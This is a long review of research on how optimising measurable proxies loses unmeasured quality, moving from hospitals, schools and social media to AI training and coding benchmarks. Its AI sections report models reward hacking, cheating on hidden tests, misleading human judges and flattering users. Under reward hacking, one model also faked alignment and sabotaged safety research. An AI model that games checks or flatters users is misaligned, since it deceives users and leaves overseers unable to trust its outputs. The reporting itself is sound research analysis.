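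The official wait began when a specialist decided to admit a patient, so a hospital could shorten it by taking longer to decide. Later research by Marques and others, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014), found that official waits fell sharply from 2006 to 2009 but the total time patients spent waiting for hospital care did not. This was because patients with shorter official waits spent longer having tests and assessments first.

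Propper and colleagues used the same official definition of a wait, so some of the 13-day reduction they found may also reflect waiting that moved to an earlier stage. The increase in admissions is harder to dismiss, because those people did have their operations. The targets probably did some good, though perhaps less than the official figures implied. The study shows no actual loss among treated patients, but it can't rule one out among those who left the list. If hospitals lengthened the earlier stage, that was probably an ideal loss, because they could have used the same ingenuity to treat people.

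### Two kinds of pressure on Texas schools

In the 1990s, Texas rated its high schools by the share of pupils who passed exams in reading, writing and mathematics at about the age of 16. A school's rating depended on its lowest pass rate in any subject for any large ethnic or low-income group. If that rate fell below a set threshold, Texas rated the school Low-Performing, which could lead to dismissals or closure. Schools that did well could be rated Recognized.

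Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, followed nearly 900,000 pupils into adulthood. The pass rate needed to avoid the bottom rating rose from 25% in 1995 to 50% in 2000, so a school could be safe one year and at risk the next without changing at all. This allowed Deming and colleagues to compare pupils from the same school who had faced different amounts of pressure. The effects were largest for pupils who had failed an exam two years earlier:

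| Effect on pupils who had failed an earlier exam | School at risk of a Low-Performing rating | School close to a Recognized rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the mathematics exam on time | up 4.7 percentage points | no clear change |
| Attended a four-year college | up 1.9 points | down 1.8 points |
| Annual earnings at 25 | up $298 | down $748 |

The same exams therefore helped weak pupils in some schools and harmed them in others. Deming and colleagues think this happened because the easiest way to improve a rating differed between schools. Schools at risk of the bottom rating were usually large and had many struggling pupils, so they had to teach mathematics better to many pupils. Their pupils went on to take more mathematics courses, including some well beyond the level of the exam, and these extra courses seem to account for most of the later gain in earnings.

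Schools close to the higher rating were smaller and had only a few pupils likely to fail. They more than doubled the chance that a weak pupil would enter special education, where results did not count towards the rating. Pupils in special education could graduate without passing the exam and usually took less mathematics. Placing weak pupils there improved the school's rating but left those pupils worse off years later.

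For those pupils this is good evidence of an actual loss, but it doesn't show that the whole system did harm. Averaged over all pupils, neither kind of pressure had a clear effect on earnings in the main comparison. All the schools were also in the same testing system, so the study can't show how the pupils would have done without it.

School ratings based on exam results are a standard example of a proxy. Earnings at 25 are closer to what parents hope for from a school, but they are a proxy too. They don't show whether someone enjoys reading or understands an election, and a 25-year-old still training to be a doctor may earn very little.

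### Report cards for heart surgeons

Surgeons can improve even a death rate without giving better care. In December 1990 New York began to publish each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and later each surgeon's. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient usually knows more than the adjustment can capture. Surgeons could therefore improve their figures by turning away patients who were sicker than the adjustment allowed for.

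In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for surgery because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Early studies of the New York scheme looked at people who had the operation and found large improvements. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked instead at elderly people who had a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. Hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have hardly any control over who has a heart attack. Dranove and colleagues compared changes in the two states with changes in the rest of the country between 1987 and 1994, using records of about 1.8 million patients.

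Bypass operations became more common after the report cards, but only for healthier patients, meaning those who had not been in hospital in the year before their heart attack. These patients gained little from the extra surgery. Sicker patients did not get more bypasses, and they got less angioplasty, in which a doctor widens a blocked artery with a small balloon. They were also more likely to return to hospital with heart failure, by roughly 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and somewhat more likely to have another heart attack. One version of the analysis found that more of them died, but the other found no clear difference. Hospital spending on the average patient rose by about 4%.

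Dranove and colleagues repeated the usual analysis on bypass patients alone and found that the share who died within a year had fallen by about one percentage point. They attribute this apparent improvement to a healthier mix of patients rather than better surgery.

This is the strongest evidence of an overall loss among these cases, because the published measure improved while the health of the people it was supposed to protect got worse. The result for sicker patients held up when Dranove and colleagues compared against only three nearby states, though the rise in spending was no longer clear.

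They also found that sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have suited them better. They suggest that a report card covering everyone with a given illness, including those who never have surgery, would keep this benefit and give doctors less reason to avoid difficult cases. Their data end within four years of the first report cards, too soon to show whether bad surgeons eventually improved or stopped performing the operation.

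A crude time limit saved lives while publishing a death rate made patients sicker, even though the death rate was much closer to what people care about. Surgeons could improve the death rate by changing which patients it covered. The Texas schools close to a Recognized rating also changed who was counted when they moved pupils into special education. Emergency departments couldn't turn people away and had only a few patients near the limit at once, so they mostly had to work faster. A few cases can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to ask who counts towards any target and who decides that, as well as what the target leaves out.

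### Nursing homes run for profit

Private-equity firms buy companies with investors' money, usually hoping to sell them at a profit within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studied American nursing homes that such firms had bought. These homes took in healthier patients on average, so a simple comparison of death rates would have made them look safer than they were. The researchers allowed for this by using how far patients lived from different homes, since people tend to choose one nearby. They found that going to a home owned by private equity substantially increased a short-stay patient's risk of dying. Nurse staffing also fell.

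This is an actual loss for the patients, but it is only partly a case of optimising a proxy. The owners wanted profit and measured profit. Profit is a proxy only from the public's point of view, because governments and patients rely on the profit motive to produce good care, on the assumption that bad homes will lose customers. That assumption is weak when the customers are frail and someone else is paying.

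Most American nursing homes were already run for profit, so the study mainly tests the effect of increasing optimisation pressure, as new owners pursue profit harder. It doesn't show that the profit motive did harm at the earlier, lower level of pressure.

### Value that GDP leaves out

Measures can miss gains as well as losses. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts the market value of what a country produces, so a free map on a phone adds little to it beyond the value of its advertising. If a family stops buying road atlases and uses the free map, GDP may fall even though the family gets lost less often.

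Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, tried to estimate what GDP leaves out. They asked large numbers of people whether they would give up a free service for a period in return for a given sum of money. In some experiments, they held some people to their answers and paid them. A service's value to the typical user is the sum that half its users would accept and half would refuse.

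The answers implied that free digital services were worth far more to people than they paid for them. Search engines were worth the most, followed by email and maps, while social media was worth much less. Economists call the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it consumer surplus. Almost none of the surplus from these services appeared in GDP.

Unmeasured value can therefore grow a lot while people pursue something else. The companies that built these services were mostly trying to attract users and sell advertising, and no government had a target for helping people find their way. This counts against any general claim that whatever a society fails to measure will decline. At most it shows an ideal loss, if more government attention would have led to more free services.

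### When people would pay to escape

The estimates assume that people are better off with a service if they demand money to give it up. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* by paying a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for about a month before the 2018 elections. Most users wanted a substantial payment, which suggests that they valued Facebook highly. Yet those who left reported being slightly happier than those who stayed. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Many kept using Facebook less after the payments ended.

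A much larger experiment before the 2020 election had a similar result. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and other colleagues reported that people who left either platform for several weeks felt slightly better on average.

One possible explanation is that people overestimate how much they will miss a daily habit. Another is that they value things besides their mood. The people who left Facebook in 2018 knew less about the news, and some may reasonably have thought that being informed was worth feeling slightly worse. The price at which someone will give something up and their answers to a happiness survey are both proxies for how much good it does them. The two disagreed here, and the experiments can't settle which was more accurate.

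A bigger problem arises when how much a person loses by leaving depends on who else stays. Suppose we score how well a student's life goes, using invented numbers. The score is 0 if a social platform does not exist, −5 if everyone at the university uses it, including the student, and −30 if everyone except the student uses it, because the student then misses every invitation.

A hundred students like this one would gain 500 units of value between them if the platform disappeared. But if an economist asked each of them how much money they would need to leave it, each would say 25, and the platform would appear to create 2,500 units of value. Each student answers on the assumption that everyone else will stay, so the answer mostly reflects how bad it is to be left out.

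In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found that American college students, on average, wanted to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram on their own, but would pay to have other students leave along with them. Many active users said they would prefer a world without the platform.

The result suggests that those students suffer an actual loss, which the standard measure of consumer surplus counts as a gain. It is less clear that the platforms caused the loss by optimising a proxy. People who don't go to a popular meeting place are left out even if nobody designed it to keep visitors there. The finding also may not apply to older people, or to services such as maps, where a driver with a paper atlas doesn't become worse off when other drivers use their phones.

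### What the feed chooses

A more direct test of optimisation would keep the platform the same and change only what it optimises. Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, showing first the ones an algorithm expects a user to click on, like or reply to. Engagement is a proxy for what users want to see, and the platforms optimise it about as hard as anyone optimises a proxy.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited the ranking algorithm on Twitter, now X. They showed users posts the algorithm had picked for them and the latest posts from accounts they followed, and asked what they thought of each. The algorithm's political posts were angrier and more hostile to the other side, and they left readers with a worse opinion of their opponents. Users did not prefer these political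 posts to the ones they would have seen in date order, though across posts of all kinds they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices.

By users' own account, engagement ranking made the feed slightly better overall. It may still have harmed political life. Someone who enjoys an angry post suffers only a small part of the harm from a more hostile country, so asking users what they like would not detect that harm.

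Ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see also had a drawback, at least for political posts. When Milli and colleagues tried it, the feed became less angry and less hostile. But the posts that disappeared came disproportionately from the other political side, so users might have heard less from people they disagreed with.

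## Do AI systems lose unmeasured quality when trained on a measure?

Training a language model on a score changes what it writes, whereas a ranking algorithm only chooses among posts that people have already written. The effect resembles the way a school under pressure changes what it teaches, but a model is far easier to study. Researchers can keep a copy from before the training, give both versions the same tasks, and have a judge that played no part in the training assess the results. A clear difference between the versions must come from the training, because there are no other changes, such as a school's budget cuts or new head teacher, that could explain it.

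Such experiments can test one part of Christiano's argument, that machine learning helps more with goals that people can measure quickly than with other goals. They can also show whether performance on the other goals improves more slowly than the score or gets worse.

### A large model in place of the truth

To find where training on a proxy starts to do harm, researchers need a great many judgements of true quality, and paying people for them is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by letting a large reward model decide what counted as true value. Their experiment worked like this:

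1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and a rough guide to its size) and called it the gold model.
2. They used the gold model's scores to pick the better of two answers to the same request, and repeated this to produce 100,000 comparisons.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these choices. These were the proxies.
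4. They optimised a language model's answers against one proxy at a time and tracked the gold score.

The researchers optimised for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model wrote n answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they adjusted the model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and could later fall while the proxy score kept rising.

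Simple formulas fit the results well. Let R be the gain in gold score, and let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised answers have drifted from the original model's. Then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. For best-of-n, the distance depends only on the number of answers, since d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the formula gives:

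| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gain peaks at about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 is slightly worse than choosing from 1,000 but still far better than taking the first answer, so there is an ideal loss but no actual loss. With these values, the gain would disappear only when choosing from nearly 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can take a model much further from its starting point. Its gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, and beyond that the model is worse than before training.

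Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it on up to 60,000. That makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to all the results afterwards.

With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This is slight evidence for Hanson's view that cleverer agents are not worse agents. However, the researchers tried only two sizes, and they thought neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

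Independent, normally distributed error can't explain why the gold score fell, and even heavy-tailed error could only bring it back down to its starting level. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training examples, the proxy may keep rewarding length when extra words no longer help. They compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the objective leaves out things that matter.

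The gold model is itself a proxy for human raters, who sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to *appear* to grasp a ball. If the gold model shares the raters' errors, answers that exploit those errors raise the gold score. The proxies and the gold model may also share mistakes that no person would make. In either case, true quality could have peaked before the gold score did.

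### How much pressure a measure can take

Some newer training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly to match people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the second judge. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. The problem therefore also occurs without a separate reward model. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, because a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well as Gao's formula.

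Gao and colleagues never found a neat rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

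√(min{log M, K}).

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, where M is the amount of data and K is the drift allowed. A developer who allows little drift can't make full use of the data, while one who allows a lot soon runs out of information about which answers are better. Further optimisation then risks selecting for the proxy's mistakes. The best K therefore grows very slowly, with the logarithm of M. In the simplest version of the rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

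The formal argument from incomplete objectives did not establish how much optimisation pressure counts as extreme. On this account, the threshold depends on how much the developer has learned about what people want, and even a huge amount of extra data only slightly raises it.

The rule fitted well for proxies of several sizes and for two methods of optimisation. For the smallest proxy, though, its fit was indistinguishable from that of growth in proportion to log M itself. The theory assumes that the true values of different answers are independent and normally distributed. The gold model again stood in for people, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

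### More approval, but no more correct answers

Researchers can avoid relying on a gold model by using tasks with known right answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used questions about long passages and programming problems. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on rewards designed to imitate human approval. They recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the programmers had ten.

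The judges approved of more answers after the training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. On problems that both versions of a model got wrong, the judges became much more likely to accept the wrong answer:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
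| Questions, reward based on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In a pilot study, the programmers mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. To imitate this, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. After training, its incorrect programs could pass every test a judge wrote, even though the model had never seen them. The incorrect programs also became more tangled and harder to read, so judges had to rely on testing more than on following the logic.

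Readability is the clearest loss of unmeasured value here. About as many answers were right as before, so users who always trusted the model would be no worse off, but careful users would be worse off because they now caught fewer of the errors when checking.

When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the problem came from the proxy rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The size of the effect may depend on the strict time limits, and the models were small even by 2024 standards. Still, the judges were at least as diligent when they assessed models trained on the proxy. The programmers spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes.

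### Competing for an audience

A company that sells through a language model may care only whether customers buy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, which takes its title from Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models to win customers, votes or attention. They used two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters. For each task, a model wrote competing messages based on real source material, such as a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article.

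The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people. These simulated people commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In a second version, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked messages written before and after training for false or harmful content.

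This is what happened with text feedback. The gain is the number of percentage points above 50 that the trained model scored in direct contests with its untrained self:

| Task | Model | Gain with the audience | Type of falsehood | Messages with it before | Messages with it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
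| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in campaign messages and encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts also increased, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model said in a sales pitch that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. Another model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80 in a social media post.

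El and Zou's best-known figures sound more dramatic, partly because they are relative increases and partly because some combine results from different training runs. They report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose only 5.7% in the run that produced the 6.3% gain. The 4.9% gain in votes and the 22.3% rise in disinformation also come from different models. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, come from the same run.

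Overall, the results still suggest that competing for approval makes models somewhat less honest, but two of them don't fit this explanation well. Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more engagement. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly any more persuasive, so part of the change may come from retraining a model on its own writing, regardless of who chose the examples. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the effect comes from the audience's choices.

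The other main limit is that the audience was simulated. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). That supports the gain in persuasion, but doesn't show whether real customers would have punished the deception once the product arrived. The simulated customers never received a product, so deception could not hurt a seller's reputation.

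### Code that passes its tests

Programming has become the most useful place to look for lost quality, because developers can train and evaluate models on automated tests but still want code that people can understand and maintain. In open-source projects, maintainers decide whether to merge each proposed change, called a pull request, into the main code. Their judgement can serve as a held-out measure for code that has already passed its tests.

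*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, makes a small comparison between test results and reviewers' judgments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large software projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests and thought that none was ready to merge. Only four of those had passed the tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the code that had passed, while the original maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks, so the model's code could still save time.

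METR (2026) followed this with a stronger study. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models released between 2024 and late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores solutions with automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human contributions that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such judgements vary. Even allowing for this, they would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the tests.

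Some of the rejected code didn't solve the problem or broke something else, and some worked but was badly written or ignored the project's standards. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a pull request after feedback. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of doing better. As OpenAI has pointed out, tests can also be too strict, because those written to check one developer's solution may reject another that works equally well. METR's maintainers found only one such case in a small sample of 27 problems.

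These results show that test scores overstate how useful the code is, but they don't show that training on tests made it worse. Maintainers accepted a larger share of newer models' code, although the acceptance rate seemed to rise about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR considers the evidence for this difference weak. The main improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. Unmeasured quality therefore seems to have improved here, though more slowly than the score. But developers train models on much besides tests, so this is a weaker check on the effects of training on a proxy than Wen and colleagues' experiment.

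### When a model cheats

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

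The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Even the lowest has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR believed from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software tasks, so the highest figure probably reflects its cheating more than its ability. A model that cheats on an evaluation at first distorts only the measurement, as police officers do when they leave complaints unrecorded. It does more direct harm if it also cheats on work that a customer needs. METR adds that the wording of the tasks can affect how much a model cheats.

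Learning to cheat on a measure can also lead a model to behave badly in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to the reward. It faked agreement with its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research. Competition between tasks can't easily explain this, because sabotage didn't help the model pass its coding tests. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks largely stopped the wider bad behaviour, even though the model still cheated. The effect of the training seems to have depended on what cheating meant in context, which is closer to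 the popular explanation of the day-care fine than to the economists' model.

### More code, faster

Teams that use AI to write code faster may put speed ahead of quality, although they are not training a model on a measure. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely problems rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 41%, and both increases lasted.

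He and colleagues also found that the extra warnings and complexity slowed later work. Scott's spruce plantations followed a similar pattern, with an excellent first harvest that used up something later ones needed. More code naturally produces more warnings, but complexity still increased after the researchers adjusted for how fast the projects were growing.

This is fairly good evidence that code quality fell. It is weaker evidence of an overall loss, because in the first two months users may have gained features they wanted. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and later tools may be better at keeping code simple. The researchers also had to use each project's settings files to infer when it adopted Cursor. Projects that adopted it may have differed from the others in ways the matching did not account for, such as a plan to expand quickly.

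Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same developers, they would be producing less than half as many releases per unit of activity as before. This is a good reason not to treat coding activity as a measure of useful work, but it isn't evidence that value fell, because releases still rose and code that adds little also takes little effort when an AI writes it. The extra code destroys value only if it does harm, for example by making the software harder to repair or by taking up time people would have spent on something better.

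Extra code can use up reviewers' time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company with a "2x mandate" as AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

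Developers merged AI-written pull requests at the same rate as others, even though the AI-written ones were larger. This is some evidence against a loss of quality, but it is weaker late in the study, when the company began to let some changes merge with only an AI's approval. The AI-written pull requests that people did review received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Reviewers may have found more to fix, or larger changes may just take longer to read.

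The same doubt applies to open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most AI-assisted pull requests were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. In METR's study, maintainers had to judge each pull request and explain any rejection, so their decisions are a much better second opinion than an ordinary merge.

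*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from AI developers. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI, and people typically reviewed these less often than the rest, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. Much of the gap may therefore come from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code, rather than from a general habit of reviewing such code less.

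## Is the loss noticed and corrected?

A loss that people notice and correct within a week does little lasting damage, but it can grow very large if nobody notices for thirty years. Christiano predicted that people would eventually lose the ability to repair bad measures, while the sceptic who told the story of Dantzig's diet expected people to spot bad results quickly.

To repair a measure, someone has to suspect a loss, someone has to show that it is real, and whoever controls the measure has to change it. Any of these steps can take a long time. New York began publishing death rates for heart surgery in December 1990, but the study that found harm to sicker patients came out in 2003. Its data ended in 1994, so most of the delay came after the evidence existed.

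### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. The new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

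OpenAI's checks before the release included offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, so the company was partly judging the model by the same kind of signal it had just used to train it.

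Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning for the company to deploy a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

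OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test liked it. Complaints soon spread, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of ChatGPT praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

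Defenders of measurement can point out that OpenAI withdrew the update within about five days of starting to release it. Ordinary users noticed the problem without any special test, and the company listened to them.

Critics can reply that the numerical checks did not detect the problem. The only hint before the release was a vague human impression, which OpenAI overruled because the numbers looked good. The flattery was also extreme enough that people mocked it or were alarmed. A slightly more agreeable model might have passed the same tests without complaint. OpenAI had released several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness over the previous year, and without a test for sycophancy it could easily have missed a small shift in one of them.

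Withdrawing the model was also quicker than fixing the measure. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. On 2 May it was still adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and it promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests looked good. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than a thumbs-up, but it could still reward flattery, because people who enjoy constant flattery may stay satisfied for years.

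### Two coding benchmarks

Flaws in coding benchmarks took longer to come out. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, asks models to fix real problems reported in 12 open-source projects. A model writes its fix without seeing the tests that will check it. Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them. The result, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of progress in AI coding.

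By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising only slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. For example, one set of tests required a function called get_annotation, but the problem description never mentioned that name.

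About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, were still flawed after some 5,100 expert reviews in 2024. If nobody could solve these problems without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer without it would score only about 84%.

Some models had probably seen some of the test problems during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about that parameter from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

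In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company retracted its recommendation less than five months after making it.

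OpenAI dropped both benchmarks soon after showing they were flawed. Showing this took much longer for SWE-bench Verified, about 18 months from its release. OpenAI audited that benchmark because its score had stalled, so it might have looked later if models had kept memorising answers fast enough to keep the score rising. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

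This was mainly a loss of information, like the one in Goodhart's original remark. The audits don't show that anyone's software got worse. But OpenAI also tracks coding ability to help judge how dangerous its models might be, so a misleading score could lead to a bad decision about safety.

### What an audit can miss

The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that a model often failed, leaving out the other 362. This is a good way to find tests that reject correct code but a poor way to find tests that accept bad code, because the bad code will mostly be among the problems that models pass. An auditor who looks only at failures will tend to conclude that the models are better than their scores. OpenAI's separate search for memorised answers partly corrected for this, since its findings counted against the models.

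OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro did look for tests that were too easy to pass. Human reviewers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. In a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, the figure was 4.1%. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged. Nobody examined the other 445 as closely, so OpenAI may have missed some broken tasks.

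Even a perfect audit of this kind would compare the tests only with the task description. It would not show whether a project's maintainers wanted the code, which METR could find out only by asking them. Auditors can find only departures from the standard they apply, so a school inspector who checks whether a reading test was fair will learn nothing about the school's music teaching.

### Ways to find a loss

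Researchers have found hidden losses in several ways, each with its own costs:

| Method | Example | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out measure | Inspectors' citations revealed neglected parts of nursing-home care | Someone has to choose the right thing to measure |
| Unannounced audit | Secret inspectors found worse goods in Chinese factories | Inspectors are expensive, and workers may resent them |
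| Human judgement | Testers sensed that GPT-4o was slightly off | Impressions are vague and easy to overrule |
| Long follow-up | Researchers found lower earnings among some former Texas pupils | The answer comes too late for those pupils |
| Withdrawing the reward | UK doctors recorded less care once payments stopped | Patients may miss care that the payments had secured |

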